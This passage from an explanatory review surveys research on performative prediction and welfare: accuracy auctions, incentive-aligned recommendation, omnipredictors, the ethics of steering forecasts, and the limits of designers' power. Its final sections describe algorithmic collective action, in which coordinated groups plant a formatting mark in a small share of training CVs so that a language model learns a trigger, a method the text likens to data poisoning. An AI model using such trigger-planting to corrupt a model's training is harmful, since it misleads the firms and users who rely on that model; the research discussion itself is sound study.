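The reaction that matters may also come from people the predictor never scores. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated a language model that chooses between two sellers' subscriptions for a consumer. The model picked the best available option 84 percent of the time when it had a calculator, but only 69 percent of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each contract. If all combinations of offers were equally common, consumers would be better off with the calculator.

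Ning then let the sellers choose their markups and how confusingly they described their fees. In the worst equilibrium for consumers, they gained 32.92 with the calculator and 53.06 with verified totals, in the simulation's units. A buyer that makes few mistakes can still reward high prices if it makes those mistakes on the most profitable contracts. The reversal is uncertain. When Ning resampled the scenarios and recomputed the equilibria, the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77.

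### Bidding for a correct prediction

In the collective-risk game, the designer knows what everybody stands to gain. Usually only the people affected know this, and they may have a reason to exaggerate. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, address this problem for predictions that people want to be correct, such as medical diagnoses. Their measure of welfare is the average of

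v × (1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if it is wrong),

where v is the value of a correct prediction to that person. If a designer simply asked for these values, everyone would claim the maximum. In an accuracy auction, people in the training data instead bid for correct predictions. The designer trains the model with each person's bid as the weight on their case. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it.

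Suppose a model can be right about Ana, or about both Ben and Cara, but not about all three. A correct prediction is worth $50 to Ana, $20 to Ben and $10 to Cara. A model trained for accuracy would be right about Ben and Cara, which is worth $30 in total. The auction selects Ana and charges her $30. Bidding more would not change her price, and bidding less than $30 would lose her a prediction worth more than it costs. If a correct prediction were worth only $25 to her, she would have to pay $30 to win it, so she would do better to bid honestly and lose.

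Honest bidding is the best strategy whatever others bid, as in the sealed-bid auction at the start. This is because, for a broad class of models, Sadi and colleagues prove that raising the weight on a person's case can never turn a correct prediction for that person into a wrong one. An honest bidder also never pays more than the prediction is worth.

The payments can still use up the benefit. Ana is only $20 better off after paying, while Ben and Cara would have gained $30 without paying anything. Unless they get the money back in some form, the three would have been better off with the accurate model.

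Sadi and colleagues therefore study how large the payments become. People pay only if the model is right about them and would have been wrong if it had ignored their case. With standard linear models, a larger training set puts more people near the boundary between the two predictions but gives each of them less influence over it. These effects cancel out, so the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however many people take part. With nearest-neighbour models, which classify each person by a few similar cases, individuals keep their influence, so total payments grow at least in proportion to the number of people if the data are noisy. Only people in the training data pay, so later users get the model's predictions free.

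Sadi and colleagues tried the method on US census data, using values they chose themselves. When the values depended on working hours, training for welfare raised it by up to 5 percent with little loss of accuracy. When they depended on the outcome being predicted, the largest gain was 23 percent, but accuracy fell by 21 percent. At most 20 people had to pay. Sadi and colleagues did not test the method with real bids, and they note that people in experiments often fail to bid honestly even when honesty is their best strategy.

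They also acknowledge that some people can't afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them, and that the few who pay may come mostly from one social group. A designer could cover the payments, but the auction would still depend on people wanting correct predictions. A loan applicant who is likely to default would pay for a wrong prediction, because it would get the loan approved.

### When both sides want the right answer

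Most research on strategic classification assumes that people, like the loan applicant, want a favourable prediction. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) point out in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* that search engines and recommendation systems make predictions for their users rather than about them. For example, a customer who dislikes wool coats has no reason to trick a shop into recommending one.

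A prediction task is called incentive-aligned if some classifier makes no more errors after people have responded to it than the best classifier makes on unaltered data. Suppose a shop uses browsing history to predict whether customers will like a coat and is right 70 percent of the time, while the customers themselves would be right 90 percent of the time. If customers can easily edit their profiles to get better recommendations, their edits give the shop information it didn't have.

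A shop in this position should explain how its recommendations work so that customers can make useful changes, although the college in the earlier example could sometimes benefit from hiding its admission bar. The shop also needs a training method that accounts for those changes. Levanon and Rosenfeld tested one on ratings of 300 coats by 290 people, with simulated profile edits based on each person's past experience. Their method beat a standard one once people could draw on four past ratings, and the improvement reached 6.4 percent with 24 ratings.

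The simulated shop's only goal was to predict correctly, but a real shop may earn more by recommending expensive coats. If so, its customers have less reason to help it learn what they will buy.

### One predictor for many objectives

A school may not know in advance which objective it will want. The board may change, or tutoring may become more expensive. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, show how to train one predictor that can serve many objectives, including some that conflict. They assume that a decision can change a person's outcome but not the features used to predict it. The predictor then estimates

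p(x, d) = chance of a good outcome for someone with features x after decision d.

For each objective, the school works out the expected result of every available decision and chooses the best. Suppose it has three kinds of student:

| Chance of passing without a tutor | Chance with a tutor | Decision for the most accurate forecasts | Decision for the most passes | Decision if a tutor must add at least 0.35 |
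|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No tutor | Tutor | No tutor |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Tutor | Tutor | No tutor |

If the school optimises for accuracy, it will not give the second kind of student a tutor, because failure without one is easier to predict than a result with one, when the student has an even chance of passing. The school can see this and change the objective without training a new predictor.

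So far this is a conditional forecast, like those in the discussion of decision makers. Kim and Perdomo add that the predictor can be wrong about some students as long as, for each objective on a chosen list, it leads to decisions about as good as those of the best rule in a chosen collection. They call such a predictor a performative omnipredictor and prove that a fairly simple one exists however complicated the true probabilities are. The number of cases needed to train it grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, so preparing for many of them takes little extra data.

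The data must come from a period when the school assigned decisions at random, which may mean withholding tutors from students who need them. The method also does not cover people who change their features to game a score, so a lender whose applicants alter their phone use, for example, could not rely on the guarantee.

### What counts as a good outcome?

Welfare is harder to define than accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a default reduces a lender's profit and also impoverishes the borrower, a harm that ordinary training leaves out. They cite research showing that common fairness requirements, such as equal accuracy for creditworthy people in every group, may fail to help a disadvantaged group in the long run. The designer can also game a stated measure. A school that wants a higher pass rate can set an easier exam, just as the teacher with a bonus for test scores can neglect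 creative thinking.

Sadi and colleagues reply that accuracy involves a judgement about welfare too, because it treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone. This is a good reason not to treat accuracy as the neutral default. But the hospital still has to weigh an extra month of life against severe side effects.

The group's total payoff also doesn't show who bears the cost. In the ten-player game, there are 252 ways to name five cooperators. All 252 forecasts would come true and leave the group with $900, but each would make a different set of people pay $20 each, so a forecaster that maximised both accuracy and total welfare would still be choosing who pays.

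Another objection is that steering people for their own good overrides their choices. The middle person in the row of three cooperates only because of a misleading forecast, and would regret it if they learned the truth. Góis and colleagues write that deliberately publishing a wrong prediction "is not an ethical option", although their welfare-trained predictor gives up accuracy to increase cooperation. Their argument is stronger when any of several forecasts would come true if published and someone must choose one, as with the start-up founder.

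A designer could therefore use welfare only to choose among correct forecasts, as LawZero's scaffold can. This rule would select one of the 252 good forecasts in the ten-player game and forbid the deception in the row of three. But the weaker group of students would hear 0.4, the only correct figure, and 40 percent would pass instead of 70. That loss seems worth accepting for a public forecaster, whose influence depends on being believed, especially if the school can pay for tutors instead.

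Publishing several scenarios would leave more of the choice to the public. Góis and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a complicated message, and that the number of scenarios will also affect what people do.

A designer with this much influence may also put its own interests first. The calculation used to find forecasts that increase cooperation would work just as well with profits in place of welfare. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner quote a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers away from offers not featured in the Buy Box".

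### Limiting the designer's power

One safeguard is to limit performative power, for example through competition, so that a firm gains little by steering people's behaviour. Outsiders can measure this power, as in the search-engine experiment, without judging the firm's intentions. But limiting it also limits helpful influence. If ten rival forecasters each named different people in the collective-risk game, players would have no obvious list to follow.

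Separating the forecast from the decision, as in LawZero's design, still allows the system to be used to help people. A public body could set and inspect the objective, and Kim and Perdomo's method would let it change the objective without needing a new predictor. But even a public objective may favour the interests of whoever chose it.

The people being scored therefore need some influence over the objective. They could vote on it, approve it through representatives, or place bids as in the accuracy auction. These arrangements need the designer's consent. If the designer refuses, people may still have some leverage through the data they supply.

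### How many people does it take to move a model?

Workers on online platforms have a reason to try to influence what a firm's model learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that agree to change their data so that the model learns something useful to them. For example, freelancers might add an unusual formatting mark to their CVs and label those CVs as showing a valuable skill. The model learns to connect the mark with the skill, and later assigns the skill to any CV that carries the mark.

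Let α be the group's share of the training data and ξ the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. If the firm trains the best possible classifier, the chance that the mark works is at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

The group only has to outnumber the other people who use the same mark. If one ordinary CV in 10,000 has the mark, a group that supplies one CV in 1,000 will succeed at least 90 percent of the time.

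The researchers tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten skills. When they changed both the text and the labels, altering fewer than 100 CVs, a fraction of a percent, was enough for near-perfect success. When they could change only the text, they needed to alter a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence. The researchers made the changes themselves, so the experiment shows how few people a campaign would need but doesn't test whether freelancers could organise one.

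Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this to income. Suppose a platform's promotion raises a freelancer's earnings by $50, and the mark itself doesn't put off clients. A mark that works 90 percent of the time then earns each member at least $45 more on average. The more influence the platform's predictions have, the more the group gains by changing them. If the platform promotes a fixed number of people, though, some of that gain comes from other freelancers.

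Later research finds several obstacles. *Sync or Sink* (2025) reports that mistakes in carrying out the plan weaken a group, especially mistakes in the labels, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than a large, careless one. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) finds that differential privacy, a form of training that protects individuals by limiting how much any one person's data can affect a model, can also make collective action harder. Freelancers may also wait for others to do the work, since anyone can benefit from copying a mark once the model has learned it.

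Groups can also interfere with each other. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on each group's success when several act on the same model, and check them on classifiers trained with synthetic and US census data. Suppose one group links a mark to a label in 0.3 percent of the data, another links it to a different label in 0.2 percent, and ordinary use of the mark is negligible. The larger group wins by only 0.1 percent of the data. If the two groups agreed on a label, 0.5 percent of the data would link the mark to it.

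Hardt and colleagues don't regard such groups as attackers, because their members pursue legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. Technically, however, the groups' method closely resembles data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data. Defences against fraudsters may therefore also stop a union from influencing the model, and leaving the model open to the union may expose it to fraud.

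Collective action also favours people who can coordinate and who control their own data. Patients in intensive care can't edit their medical records the way freelancers can edit their CVs. They need a say in the objective before deployment, through representatives who can reject the hospital's measure of a good outcome.
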